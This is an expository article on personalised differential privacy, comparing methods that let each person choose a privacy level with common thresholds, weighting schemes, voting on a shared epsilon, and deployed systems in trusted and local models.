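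For counts, the team generated datasets of 1,000 people, 15% of whom had a "yes", and repeated each test 1,000 times. They also tested PE, another method of theirs, which doesn't discard anyone's record. PE picks its answer at random, favouring answers close to the true count. For each possible answer r, it finds the set of records with the smallest total ε that could be changed to make r true. It then makes r less likely than the true count by a factor of e raised to half that total. Changing one person's record can change the total by at most that person's ε, so the method meets everyone's privacy setting.

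PE was clearly the most accurate method when more than about 10% of the answers were "yes". At 30%, its error was less than half that of the next best method. When "yes" answers were rarer, Sample was the most accurate, since most of the records it dropped were "no" answers, which would not have added to the count.

Those are large gains, but the baselines were weak. Jorgensen and colleagues give their results only as plots, but their formulas imply that at the default settings, with a true count of about 150, Minimum is typically off by 141 and Threshold by 137. A collector that ignored the data and always answered "zero" would be off by 150. Sample is off by about 103 with t = 1, and by about 64 with t at the average setting. If the collector had scaled up Threshold's count to allow for the missing 91%, Threshold would have been off by about 39, less than either version of Sample.

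The gains also depended on some settings being very strict. In a test where the middle group's settings started at 0.5, Minimum, the simplest way to satisfy everybody, became the most accurate method for counts once the strictest setting rose above about 0.08.

Medians suit Sample better, because a random part of a dataset usually has nearly the same median as the whole. The test data were 1,001 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 500. Sample had considerably lower errors than both baselines, while PE did no better than Threshold. With the middle group again starting at 0.5, Sample still had the lowest errors until the strictest setting reached about 0.25.

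The third task was to predict people's incomes from facts such as their age, working hours and number of children, using 100,000 records from the US census. Jorgensen and colleagues passed the sampled records to an existing program for private linear regression. Sample clearly beat both baselines as long as the strictest setting was below 0.3. When half of the people were cautious, Sample's error was about 36% lower than Threshold's, but when few were cautious, their errors were close. Minimum was very inaccurate at the default settings, with a typical error above 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

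### Weighting people instead of dropping them

Sample uses a cautious person's record either fully or not at all. Acharya, Boenisch and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression*, keep every record and give the cautious ones less weight. Ridge regression fits a linear prediction rule while penalising large coefficients, and a number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their version, the collector finds the coefficients θ that minimise

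Σ w_u·(y_u − θ·x_u)² + λ‖θ‖²

where x_u is what the collector knows about person u, y_u is the value to predict, and w_u is the person's weight. The collector then adds random noise to the coefficients and publishes them.

The most that one person's data can change the coefficients is proportional to w_u/λ. Acharya and colleagues therefore set each weight w_u to ε_u divided by the sum of everybody's ε. Someone with a tenth of Ben's ε gets a tenth of his influence, so the same amount of noise meets both their settings exactly. The noise is proportional to 1/Σε_u. If everybody had to use the strictest setting, it would be proportional to 1/(n·ε_min) instead, which is 99 times as much noise when 99 people have ε = 1 and one has ε = 0.01.

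Acharya and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a public dataset of medical costs, with 34% of people in the cautious group, 43% in the middle and 23% at ε = 1. The table shows the average squared error on the medical data, with costs scaled from 0 to 1 and t = 1 for Sample.

| λ | Personal weights | Sample | Everyone at the strictest ε | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.261 | 345 | 0.009 |
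| 3 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 17.3 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 4.5 | 0.009 |

Personal weights reduced the error by a factor of between 80 and 1,600 compared with giving everyone the strictest ε. But predicting 0.5 for every patient would give an error of at most 0.25 on this scale, so the strict version was much worse than using no data. The gap is much smaller when the cautious minority is less extreme. In another test at λ = 1, raising the bottom of that group's ε range from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the advantage from a factor of about 1,200 to 1.5.

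The comparison with Sample is more informative. Acharya and colleagues report errors up to about 20% lower than Sample's and less variation between runs. The advantage is largest when λ is small and both methods predict badly. When each method uses its best tested λ, the difference on the medical data is less than 2%.

Acharya and colleagues did not test Threshold. Cyffers and Ziani criticise earlier work for typically comparing personal settings with giving everyone the strictest ε. They prove that a well-chosen cut-off often achieves most of the gain when estimating a mean.

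### Who picks the number

In all of these experiments, a computer drew the settings at random. The three groups were based on surveys of people's attitudes to privacy, but Jorgensen and colleagues themselves chose an ε between 0.01 and 0.2 to represent high concern.

They concede that ordinary users may not be able to pick a number that means anything to them. They imagine that an expert would instead attach values of ε to labels such as low, medium and high privacy, and that people would pick a label. For people who make no choice, the default is 1, the least private value in the range they expect people to want. They say that how to choose a suitable ε is an open problem and do not consider it further.

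## The case for one common level

If one person in a hundred is very cautious, a collector that leaves that person out loses one record and can use the other 99 at a much larger ε. This is why Cyffers and Ziani (May 2026) compare personal settings with a well-chosen cut-off. If the cut-off does nearly as well, a collector may need only one carefully chosen common level.

### Two ways to estimate an average

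In Cyffers and Ziani's test case, a trusted collector wants to know the mean of some quantity, such as income, rescaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Each person i has a value x_i and a privacy setting ε_i. A method's score is its expected squared error in the worst possible population.

The personalised method is a weighted average plus Laplace noise. The weights w_i add up to 1. Changing person i's data can move the average by at most w_i, so noise of scale η gives that person a privacy parameter of w_i/η. The collector therefore needs η to be at least w_i/ε_i for everyone. The error is

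¼ Σ w_i² + 2η²

where the first term comes from having only a sample of the population and the second is the variance of the noise.

Weights proportional to ε_i, like those in Acharya and colleagues' regression, keep the noise as small as possible. They can still be a bad choice. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade, in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, imagine 999 people with ε = 0.1 and one who doesn't care about privacy at all. Proportional weights give that one person all the influence, and the error is 1/4. The best weights bring it down to about 0.00045. They are proportional to min(ε_i, τ), where τ is a cap, and the error becomes

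(q/4 + 2) / s²

where s is the sum of everyone's capped settings and q is the sum of their squares.

To find the cap, the collector goes through people in order of increasing ε, starting with the strictest. Let A be the sum of the settings so far and B the sum of their squares. If the collector gives the next person the setting x, the error is (B + x² + 8)/(4(A + x)²), which is smallest at x = (B + 8)/A. The collector uses the smaller of this value and the person's own ε. Once one person reaches the cap, everybody with a larger ε gets the same cap.

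For example, if 1,000 people choose 0.1, then A is 100, B is 10 and the cap is 0.18. Anyone else who joins with a setting of 0.5, 5 or infinity gets 0.18. This extra privacy is free, because using their data at a larger ε would not make the estimate any better. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade also prove that no other method can beat these weights by more than a constant factor. (The constant in the proof is about 227,000, though their simulations suggest that the true figure is far smaller.)

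So even the best personalised method partly ignores people's choices. Cyffers and Ziani's alternative ignores more of them. It is the threshold method, applied to a plain average. If n_t people remain after a cut-off at t, the error is

1/(4n_t) + 2/(t·n_t)²

and the collector picks the t that makes this smallest. The formula contains only the settings, which the collector may treat as public, so tuning the cut-off in this way leaks nothing about the data.

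Suppose two people have ε = 1/2 and ε = 1. A cut-off of 1/2 keeps both, and the error is 1/8 + 2 = 17/8. A cut-off of 1 keeps only the second person, and the error is 1/4 + 2 = 9/4. The threshold method therefore uses the cut-off of 1/2. The weighted average gives the two people weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which allows a noise scale of 2/3, and the error is 5/36 + 8/9 = 37/36, slightly less than half the threshold method's error.

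Neither estimate is useful, because a collector that ignored the data and always answered 0 would have an error of at most 1/4. Cyffers and Ziani use the example only to show that the threshold method's error can be more than twice that of the best weights, even with two privacy levels.

### How far behind the threshold can fall

The smallest bound applies when some of the data are public and the rest share one privacy level. The collector then has one estimate from the private data, with error a, and one from the public data, with error b. The best weighted combination of the two has error ab/(a + b), which is at least half the smaller of a and b. A threshold does at least as well as the better of the two estimates, so its error is at most twice the optimum.

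With two finite privacy levels the bound is 4. The noise in the weighted average depends on s, the total of everyone's capped settings, and the noise in the threshold method depends on t·n_t. Each level's share of s is at most what the threshold method would get by putting its cut-off there. With two levels, s is therefore at most twice the best t·n_t, and the variance of the noise is at most four times as large. (A similar argument covers the sampling error.) With m levels, the same reasoning gives m². A second argument, based on the number of people n, gives (1 + log₂ n)², so the general bound is

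min{(1 + log₂ n)², m²}

This is 9 for a menu of low, medium and high privacy, and about 120 if each of 1,000 people picks a different ε.

These are worst cases, and the ratio is usually much smaller. The table applies the formulas above to four groups. It shows root-mean-square errors as percentages of the data's range.

| Contributors | Threshold | Best weights | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
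| 99 at ε = 1, one at 0.01 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 1.00 |
| 9,000 at 0.05, 1,000 at 0.5 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 at 0.001, 12 with public data | 14% | 10% | 1.96 |
| 9,000 at 0.003, 1,000 at 0.03 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.25 |

The second and fourth groups have the same sizes and the same tenfold difference in ε. In the second, most of the error comes from sampling, which no choice of weights can reduce much. In the fourth, the settings are so strict that most of the error comes from noise, and the two levels would contribute about equally to the total. Personal weights then allow the estimate to use both levels, while a threshold limits it to one.

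Cyffers and Ziani build their worst case by extending this balance to many levels. One person has ε = 1, two have 1/2, four have 1/4, and so on for m levels, so each level contributes 1 to the total. Wherever the collector puts the cut-off t, t·n_t stays below 2, because lowering t brings in more people but also requires more noise for everybody. The threshold method's squared error is therefore above 1/2. The weighted average uses the full total of m, and its error is at most 5/(2m²). The ratio of the two errors is at least m²/5, so no constant bound holds for every number of levels.

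With ten levels and 1,023 people, the ratio of squared errors is at least 20. Here too the threshold does worse than always answering 0, so part of the gap comes from an estimate that no sensible collector would publish. With a hundred times as many people at each level, the two methods' typical errors fall to about 0.7% and 0.35%, and the ratio falls to 4.4.

The advantage of the best weights in an earlier experiment also depends on the baseline. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade simulated 1,000 people with settings spread between about 0.02 and 7.4. Giving everyone the strictest ε produced about 67 times the squared error of the best weights, and Jorgensen and colleagues' Sample method produced about 16 times. The experiment did not include a tuned threshold, which by the formulas above would have had about 1.8 times the error of the best weights.

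Cyffers and Ziani call the gains from full personalisation modest. That seems right for the simulated group, but a factor of 4 is harder to dismiss because, as they point out, it is as useful as having four times the data. A company with a hundred million users may not care, but a clinic with 1,000 patients can't easily find another 3,000.

### What else a common level offers

The threshold method has some advantages that the error doesn't measure. Cyffers and Ziani mention easier auditing, a clearer privacy guarantee and simpler adjustments when people join or leave.

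Auditing is hard even with one level. For *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang and colleagues had to combine experiments with analysis of the operating system's code to find out how much ε Apple was using. They found that the software renewed the privacy budget every day, so there was no fixed lifetime total. If users had been able to choose from several privacy levels, an auditor would also have had to check that the software added the promised amount of noise at each one.

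A common level also makes the privacy guarantee clearer. A collector that uses a threshold can publish one number, t, that holds for everybody whose data went into the result. With personal weights, a collector would have to advertise the loosest guarantee, as in the survey of Anna and Ben.

Cyffers and Ziani's remaining argument is that people who asked for less privacy get more than they asked for. This is true, but the best weights also give them some extra privacy. In the simulation with 1,000 people, the best weights would cap everyone's privacy parameter at about 0.33, and the best cut-off for a threshold is about 0.26, so someone who had asked for 5 would get nearly as much extra privacy from the weights as from the threshold.

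In the same simulation, the best cut-off excludes the roughly 44% of the group who want the most privacy. This doesn't reduce their privacy, but it leaves them with no influence on the result. If they differ from everyone else, excluding them also biases the average, and the error formula doesn't include that bias. The best weights would include all of them, though some would count only slightly.

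The theorems cover only the mean of a single bounded quantity, with a trusted collector and Laplace noise. Nobody knows the best personalised method even for linear regression, so nobody can say how far a threshold falls short of it. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that similar results hold for other tasks. The local model differs because each device adds its own noise, so a collector that drops a cautious person's report also drops the noise in it.

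Even with a threshold, the collector still needs to ask people what they want, because it can calculate the best threshold only if it knows how many people would accept each ε. If it doesn't ask, somebody has to choose the threshold on other grounds.

### Leaving the number to experts

One answer is that experts should choose ε. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, defends differential privacy against the complaint that nobody knows how to set ε. Cyffers argues that estimating a privacy risk is hard with any method, and that people are bad at it. Many fail to see that 1/10 equals 10/100. Few could say how accurate a medical test or a spam filter has to be, either, but researchers still measure accuracy and let specialists decide how much is enough. Cyffers thinks specialists should set ε in the same way.

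A specialist might know, as a user would not, that a suitable ε depends on the number of possible answers. The two-coin yes/no survey uses an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, and 75% of its reports are true. If a survey asks which of 3,790 emoji somebody used, the same ε makes the report false 99.92% of the time. Getting 75% true reports would take an ε of about 9.3, which many people would reject as far too high. Contributors who had learned from the yes/no survey that 1 is a reasonable setting would make the emoji survey useless by insisting on it.

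Cyffers also argues that the order of magnitude of ε matters more than its exact value, and that what the number covers matters even more. This weakens the case for a fine-grained menu. If 1 and 1.5 are practically the same, people lose little by not being able to choose between them. But the argument doesn't rule out a choice between 0.1, 1 and 10, or refute Westin's view that people should control the terms on which others use their data. Cyffers defends ε as a measure and doesn't discuss whether contributors should have a say in its value.

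Relying on experts to choose ε is difficult because their choices differ by more than an order of magnitude. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) reports a median ε of 2.7 in commercial deployments, 5.8 in government and non-profit deployments, and 0.1 in the academic literature. Some of these figures apply to a day and others to a whole release, so they are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the academic figure and the other two. When Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan asked practitioners about their experiences, they found no clear consensus on how to choose ε, or even on how to approach the question. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) likewise starts from the problem that organisations choosing ε struggle to interpret what it means for the people in their data.

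*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) is more pessimistic and calls the choice of ε "unfalsifiable and indeterminate". A researcher can show that a value fails to stop a particular attack on particular data, but not that it is wrong in general, because researchers have no agreed definition of a privacy violation to test it against. Cyffers would presumably reply that this is true of any measure of privacy. Even so, if no fact settles the right level, that is a reason to give the people who bear the risk some say in it.

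An expert who works for the collector may also have a motive to choose a large ε or describe it in a flattering way. Cyffers cites the gap between the ε that Apple first advertised and the daily total that its software allowed.

### Putting it to a vote

Contributors could also choose the common level together. In *Epsilon Voting*, Kohli and Laskowski (2018) study systems in which each user reports the ε they want and a rule combines the reports into one value for everyone. They ask whether such a rule can encourage honest reports, keep those reports private, treat all users alike and still respond to what users want.

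Which rules the collector can use to set a common ε depends on people's preferences. If any preferences are possible, the only suitable rules are those Kohli and Laskowski call "randomized dictatorships with phantoms", under which at most one user affects the result. Better rules are available if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite ε and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The collector can then use the median vote, or a similar rule based on ranking the votes by size.

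The median encourages honesty. Suppose five students want 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so the median is 1. The student who wants 0.5 gains nothing by asking for 0.01, because the median stays at 1, and asking for more than 1 would move the median further from 0.5. If the collector used the average instead, asking for 0.01 would lower the result from 1.52 to about 1.42, so everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

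Single-peaked preferences are plausible for someone weighing privacy against accuracy. They are less plausible for a student who wants ε = 0.1 but thinks any value above 1 gives no protection. That student may prefer ε = 10 to ε = 2, since the statistics would be more accurate.

Unlike personal settings and thresholds, a vote can also give people weaker protection than they asked for. At the median, the students who wanted 0.1 and 0.5 get ε = 1. To avoid this, the rule would have to pick the lowest vote, and the most cautious person would again decide for everybody. A milder remedy is to let people leave after they see the result. This is much like setting a threshold at the median, because the stricter half of the voters can leave.

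### Who sets ε today

In practice, the companies choose the privacy parameter. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a system that stays inactive until a user opts in to sharing analytics. Apple then sets an ε for each event, such as typing an emoji, based on the "privacy characteristics" of the data, and limits the number of reports per day. In its more recent work on Apple Intelligence, users again choose only whether to opt in, and Apple writes that its own systems determine how much noise to add.

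*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, collects the published settings of dozens of projects. The table shows some of the projects that use the local model.

| System | ε | Period or unit |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, health data types | 2 | one day |
| Apple, popular emoji | 4 | one day |
| Apple, new words | 16 | one day |
| Google keyboard, new words | 10 | one word |
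| Microsoft Windows, time spent in apps | 1.672 | six hours |

The figures depend heavily on their units. Microsoft's is the lowest as stated, but simple addition allows up to about 6.7 a day. Google's keyboard can send up to 60 words in 60 days, for a total of up to 600 by the same method. Google also reports a much stronger central guarantee for the combined results from many people, at 0.32 per word with a tiny allowance for failure. Its older system for Chrome, RAPPOR, is no longer in use.

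No project on Ted's list lets contributors pick their own ε. As Ted says, the list is almost certainly incomplete, but it covers the best-known systems of all three companies. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) also treats ε as one of several choices that the deploying organisation must make. In November 2025, OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* announced a public registry with one row for each deployment, including its privacy parameters and the reasons for them.

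Some deployed systems give people different levels of protection, though without asking them. The US Census Bureau's demonstration tables for its County Business Patterns protect businesses differently according to their size. Google's next-word prediction models for its keyboard have an ε from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. In a Facebook dataset about shared links, 99% of users have a guarantee of 0.41 for each type of action, and the remaining 1% do not.

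The nearest thing to a personal setting is Apple's opt-in switch, which in effect offers two values of ε, zero and the one Apple has chosen. People who accept Apple's level can join, but those who want a stricter one have to stay out. If everyone chose on that basis, the switch would act as a threshold, though one that Apple had set without knowing what its users wanted.

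## How much accuracy personal settings buy in the local model

Cyffers and Ziani's bounds on the threshold method apply to a trusted collector. In the local model, dropping a cautious person's report also removes the noise in it, so comparing personal settings with a common threshold requires a new calculation.

### The noise in one report

For a yes/no question, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) be the chance that a report is true. For a single report y, the correction that Wang and colleagues give for a whole survey comes to

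(y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

At ε = 1, this turns a "yes" into 1.58 and a "no" into −0.58. At ε = 0.1, a "yes" becomes 10.5 and a "no" becomes −9.5. Both settings give the right answer on average, but the values vary far more at ε = 0.1.

Whatever the true answer, y has a variance of p(1 − p), and dividing by 2p − 1 divides that variance by (2p − 1)². The noise variance of one corrected report, which the earlier formula for n reports simply divides by n, is therefore

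V(ε) = p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² = e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²

The variance is about 99.9 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 1. For small ε, it is close to 1/ε², so cutting ε tenfold makes it about a hundred times larger.

### Combining unequal reports

Reports with stricter privacy settings can make an estimate less accurate if the collector gives them the same weight as the others. Suppose that 500 people choose ε = 0.1 and another 500 choose ε = 1. If the collector averages all 1,000 corrected reports, the noise alone gives the estimated percentage a standard error of 22.5 points. If the collector discards the 500 reports with ε = 0.1, the standard error falls to 4.29 points.

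They do no harm if the collector gives them less weight. With weights w_u that add up to 1, the noise variance of the average is Σ w_u²·V(ε_u). This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/V(ε_u), and it then equals

1 / Σ (1/V(ε_u))

In the example, the best weights give a standard error of 4.27 points, which is hardly better than dropping the strict half altogether.

Statisticians call 1/V the precision of a report. In the formula, the precisions of individual reports add up, and each person's contribution doesn't depend on what the others choose. A person at ε = 1 contributes 1.09 and a person at ε = 0.1 contributes 0.010, so it takes 109 people at ε = 0.1 to replace one at ε = 1. The 500 strict people together contribute only 5 of the total 548.

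To use these weights, the collector has to know each person's ε, or at least which reports came from people with the same ε. Having each device correct its own report before sending it would hide ε only from a casual reader, because the collector could still identify ε from the corrected value. For example, a report of 10.5 reveals an ε of 0.1.

### How much a single cut-off loses

Half-and-half groups are kind to the threshold method. Its worst case is easy to bound with a short calculation, which is an original derivation and not a published theorem. Suppose the menu has m levels, and n_k people choose level t_k. The total precision is the sum of the m terms n_k/V(t_k). If the collector puts the cut-off at t_k, it keeps at least the people who chose exactly that level, so it keeps at least that level's term. The largest of m terms can't be smaller than their average, so the best cut-off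 keeps at least 1/m of the total precision, and its squared error from noise is at most m times that of the best weights. (With a trusted collector, the corresponding bound was m².)

With two privacy levels, using the best cut-off instead of the best weights comes close to doubling the variance only if both groups give equally precise estimates. If 500 people choose ε = 1, matching their precision takes about 54,000 people at ε = 0.1. The standard error is then 4.3 points with the best cut-off and 3.0 with the best weights.

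A menu of three levels is more realistic. The next table is also only an illustration. It uses the proportions from Jorgensen and colleagues' experiments, so of 1,000 people, 540 choose ε = 0.1, 370 choose 0.5 and 90 choose 1.

| Method | Standard error from noise |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.1 | 31.6 points |
| Own settings, equal weights | 23.6 points |
| Cut-off at 1 | 10.1 points |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 9.2 points |
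| Drop the 0.1 group, weight the others | 7.2 points |
| Own settings, best weights | 7.1 points |

Personal settings with the best weights reduce the error by more than three quarters compared with giving everybody the strictest setting. The best cut-off achieves most of that reduction. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the 90 people who accept ε = 1, because a strict threshold method runs their devices at 0.5 too. If the collector lets those 90 people keep their own setting, it can drop the 540 most cautious people and lose only a tenth of a point of accuracy.

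This is awkward for one of the arguments for personal settings, that they let cautious people take part. These 540 people can take part, but together they bring as much precision as five people at ε = 1. They would be giving up a little privacy for almost no effect on the result. The accuracy gain from asking people what they want comes mostly from those who want less privacy than the common level would have given them. (All of this assumes that the groups have similar data.)

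### When some settings are very large

As with a trusted collector, weights based only on the privacy noise can give a poor estimate when somebody chooses a very large ε. If 10,000 people choose 0.1 and one chooses 10, that person's report gets more than 99% of the weight. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error is then 50 percentage points, compared with 10 if that report is ignored.

The remedy is to count the ordinary sampling error as well. Even without noise, one randomly chosen person's yes/no answer has a variance of up to 0.25 as a guide to the population. Aliakbarpour, Fallah and colleagues (2025), in *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy*, use weights proportional to

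((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

which is the same as weighting by 1/(0.25 + V(ε)). These weights level off as ε grows. The table compares the two schemes, with the weight of a report at ε = 1 set to 1.

| ε | Noise variance of one report | Weight from noise alone | Weight with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
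| 4 | 0.02 | 48 | 4.4 |

The difference is small for strict settings. It halves the influence of Ben, whose ε is 2, relative to someone at ε = 1. No report can count for more than about 4.7 times as much as one at ε = 1, so the collector gains little if people who already accept a large ε raise it further.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

A standard error measures the typical size of the error over repeated surveys. A collector that must act on a single survey may prefer a bound that the error exceeds only with some small probability β. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove such bounds for personal settings in the local model, where earlier work had bounded only the average error.

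The usual method is to split the contributors into groups, make an estimate from each group, and take the median. This works fairly well when everyone has the same ε, but personal settings can make some groups' estimates much more accurate than others. If a large survey is split into twenty groups and only five people chose a large ε, most groups will contain none of them, and the few good estimates will have little effect on the median. Aliakbarpour and colleagues instead include everyone in one weighted average and analyse its error directly.

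They assume that nobody's ε is above 1, that the true values are independent draws from one distribution between −1 and 1, and that people's settings are unrelated to their values. The squared error is then, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than

c · ln(1/β) / Σ ε_u²

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the settings or the data. They prove this both for Laplace noise and, with yes/no data, for randomised response, which needs only one bit from each device. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other method can improve on these two by more than a constant factor.

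The sum Σε_u² is thus a fair measure of how much information a group can give the collector. For 1,000 people who all choose 0.1 it is 10, and for the two groups of 500 it is 505. The 1/m argument also applies to this sum, so the best cut-off loses at most a factor of m, up to a constant, compared with any other method. The condition that ε is at most 1 matters here because someone with ε = 10 would add 100 to the sum but can't give the collector as much information as 100 people with ε = 1.

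Extra confidence loosens the error bound only a little. Lowering β from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the bound on the squared error by 2.3, and so the bound on the error by 1.5.

The second set of results concerns people who each hold many numbers, such as the minutes they spent in each of 100 apps. Aliakbarpour and colleagues treat these as a point in a ball of radius r in d dimensions. The device first moves the point at random to the surface of the ball, either straight outwards or to the opposite side, so that the average stays right. Then it picks a half of a larger sphere, usually the half that faces the point, and reports a random position on that half. A smaller ε makes the choice of half more random and the larger sphere bigger. The collector weights the reports by ε_u², and the squared error is at most of the order of

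r² · (d + ln(1/β)) / Σ ε_u²

Standard techniques would give d × ln(1/β) instead of d + ln(1/β). For 100 numbers and β = 0.1%, that is 691 instead of 107. The stated lower bound matches the d + ln(1/β) rate once Σε_u² reaches about d². With 100 numbers, this takes 10,000 people at ε = 1 or a million at ε = 0.1. For smaller groups the lower bound is weaker, which leaves open whether a better method exists.

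Their third result estimates how common each of d possible answers is. Every device uses a shared random table to compress its answer into a string of bits, picks one of the bits at random and sends it through randomised response. The largest error over all the answers is at most of the order of the square root of ln(d/β)/Σε_u². Because d appears only inside a logarithm, going from ten possible answers to 3,790 emoji raises the bound by less than half at β = 5%. The same change would make almost every report false under the simple rule for many answers. The errors are absolute, however, so the noise may still hide an emoji that one person in a thousand uses.

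### Different randomisers for different people

Work on personal settings in the local model also began with counting. Chen and colleagues' map protocol, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues credit as the first of its kind, combined the counts from its safe-region groups using the fact that small areas nest inside larger ones. This method suited maps but not data in general. Nie and colleagues later estimated histograms at several privacy levels and combined the results.

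Devices with different values of ε may also need different randomisers. Bebensee describes a method for questions with many possible answers, in which the device randomly sorts the answers into g groups and reports a noisy group number. The best g is e^ε + 1, rounded to a whole number. That gives three groups for Anna, at ε = 0.5, and eight for Ben, at ε = 2.

For numbers, the better method also depends on ε. For a value between −1 and 1, Laplace noise has a variance of 8/ε². Alternatively, the device can round the value at random to −1 or 1 and apply randomised response. At ε = 0.1, this halves the variance, from 800 to about 400. At ε = 4, its variance can be as high as 1.1, compared with 0.5 for Laplace noise, because most of the variance then comes from the rounding.

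Xue, Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Mean estimation over numeric data with personalized local differential privacy*, compared three schemes for estimating averages and found a similar pattern. PWP was best when privacy was weak, while DCP had a slight advantage when it was strong. A collector that offers a wide range of ε values may therefore do best to use more than one randomiser and choose between them according to each contributor's ε.

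All these methods require a limit, set in advance, on how large a value can be. For body temperatures between 35 and 41 degrees, a device that is set to this range has to hide differences of at most 6 degrees. If it is set to allow any value between −41 and 41, it has to hide differences of up to 82 degrees, and Laplace noise will be nearly 14 times as large.

Sun and colleagues address this problem for sums and averages, where they say earlier work on personal settings had given no meaningful error bounds. The error of their first protocol depends on the radius of the data, the largest distance of any value from zero, so it suits data centred on zero, such as gains and losses. The error of the second depends on the diameter, the largest distance between any two values, so it also suits data like the temperatures, which lie close together but far from zero. In experiments on synthetic and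 real data, both protocols were significantly more accurate than the existing methods tested.

### Repeated reports and personal windows

A taxi company that wants to count its drivers in each district every minute faces a harder problem. If the ε values of all reports add up, any fixed privacy budget runs out, and the company has to stop counting. A common compromise is to apply the budget to a sliding window, so that one driver's reports use at most ε in total over any w consecutive time slots. This hides anything that happens within one window, such as a single trip to a hospital, but gives weaker protection to a pattern that repeats over many windows.

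In *PLDP-IDS*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) let each person choose both the window and the budget. They suggest offering a menu, such as three windows combined with three budgets, so that nobody has to understand the numbers. Each device keeps a record of its past reports and does not answer if the total for the latest window would exceed the budget. Asking too often can therefore ruin the collector's statistics, but it can't reveal more than the person agreed to.

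The opening example has 10,000 drivers in five districts, all with ε = 1. A window of four slots is enough for 9,800 of them, and the other 200 want eight. If everyone has to use eight, each report gets an ε of 1/8, and the standard error of a district's share is 15.3 percentage points. If each driver uses their own window, the standard error falls to 7.5 points.

The example makes personal windows look more valuable than they are. By the same formula, a collector that used a window of four and left out the 200 stricter drivers would get 7.4 points, slightly better than with everybody included, because the example doesn't weight the two groups by precision. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2025) themselves use the threshold method in a similar example with a trusted collector, in *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy*.

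Neither figure is very good, because splitting a budget over many reports is wasteful. Precision is roughly proportional to ε², so a report at an eighth of the budget has about a sixty-fourth of the precision. It is better to have an eighth of the drivers report in each slot, each with the full budget, and then skip the next seven slots. In the example, 1,250 drivers at ε = 1 would give a standard error of about 4 points, including sampling error. An earlier system, LDP-IDS, works this way, but with the same window and budget for everybody.

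It also saves reports by publishing new estimates only in some slots. A small sample of people reports first, and the collector checks whether the figures have changed by more than the likely error of a new estimate. If they haven't, the collector repeats the old figures and keeps the remaining people for a later slot.

Personal windows complicate the schedule. If the collector asks many people in each slot, it has to return to the same people sooner. Someone with a window of eight whose turn comes every four slots may report twice in one window, so each report can use only half of the budget, while someone with a window of four reports once and can use all of it. Du and colleagues' best method therefore gives each group with the same window and budget its own sample size and its own interval between reports. It also uses the more relaxed groups' estimates when making estimates for the stricter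 groups.

Tests of the method used the movements of 10,269 taxis in Beijing over a week, the check-ins of 13,216 users of the app Foursquare, and three artificial datasets with 10,000 people each. Everyone's window and privacy budget were set at random, independently of the data. Compared with a direct extension of LDP-IDS to personal settings, the method reduced the average squared error by 52.3% on the real data and 40.8% on the artificial data. These figures correspond to reductions of roughly 31% and 23% in the typical error.

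Those percentages measure the gain from better scheduling and weighting, since the baseline method already respects personal settings. Du and colleagues also ran LDP-IDS with one common requirement, and the personalised versions did better. But the common requirement was the strictest in the group, and none of the ten methods they tested leaves out the people with the strictest requirements, so their experiments don't show how a well-chosen cut-off would compare.

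Another test, with 120,000 people in four equal groups, confirms that weights matter. The groups had privacy budgets from 0.5 to 2.5 and identical windows. When all four had the same distribution of data, weighting them by precision gave less than a third of the squared error of weighting them by size. Weighting by size has a different advantage, but only when the groups' data differ.

### Learning from a network of friends

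In a survey, a collector can make up for noisy reports with many reports from people who chose weaker privacy. The collector is less able to do so when learning about individuals from their friends. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers a social network whose server has access to users' connections but not their profiles. The server sorts users into categories, for instance to recommend content, using a graph neural network, a program that learns to classify each person from their own data combined with their neighbours'.

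Averaging over neighbours also removes some of the noise, but precision adds up over one person's friends instead of the whole population. If half of all users choose a strict setting and friendships are unrelated to privacy, one in sixteen people with four friends will have only strict friends. If a cut-off dropped the strict half, the server would have no data from those people's friends.

He and colleagues offer users a menu of privacy levels, each with its own ε. The server combines the noisy profiles of friends, friends of friends and so on, up to a chosen distance, and weights them partly by privacy level. In experiments with six datasets and three types of graph neural network, the method consistently beat the alternatives they tested, and in several settings it came close to the accuracy of a network trained on true data. They contrast it with earlier systems that give every user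 as much noise as the most cautious user requires. Much of the work with a trusted collector uses the same weak baseline.

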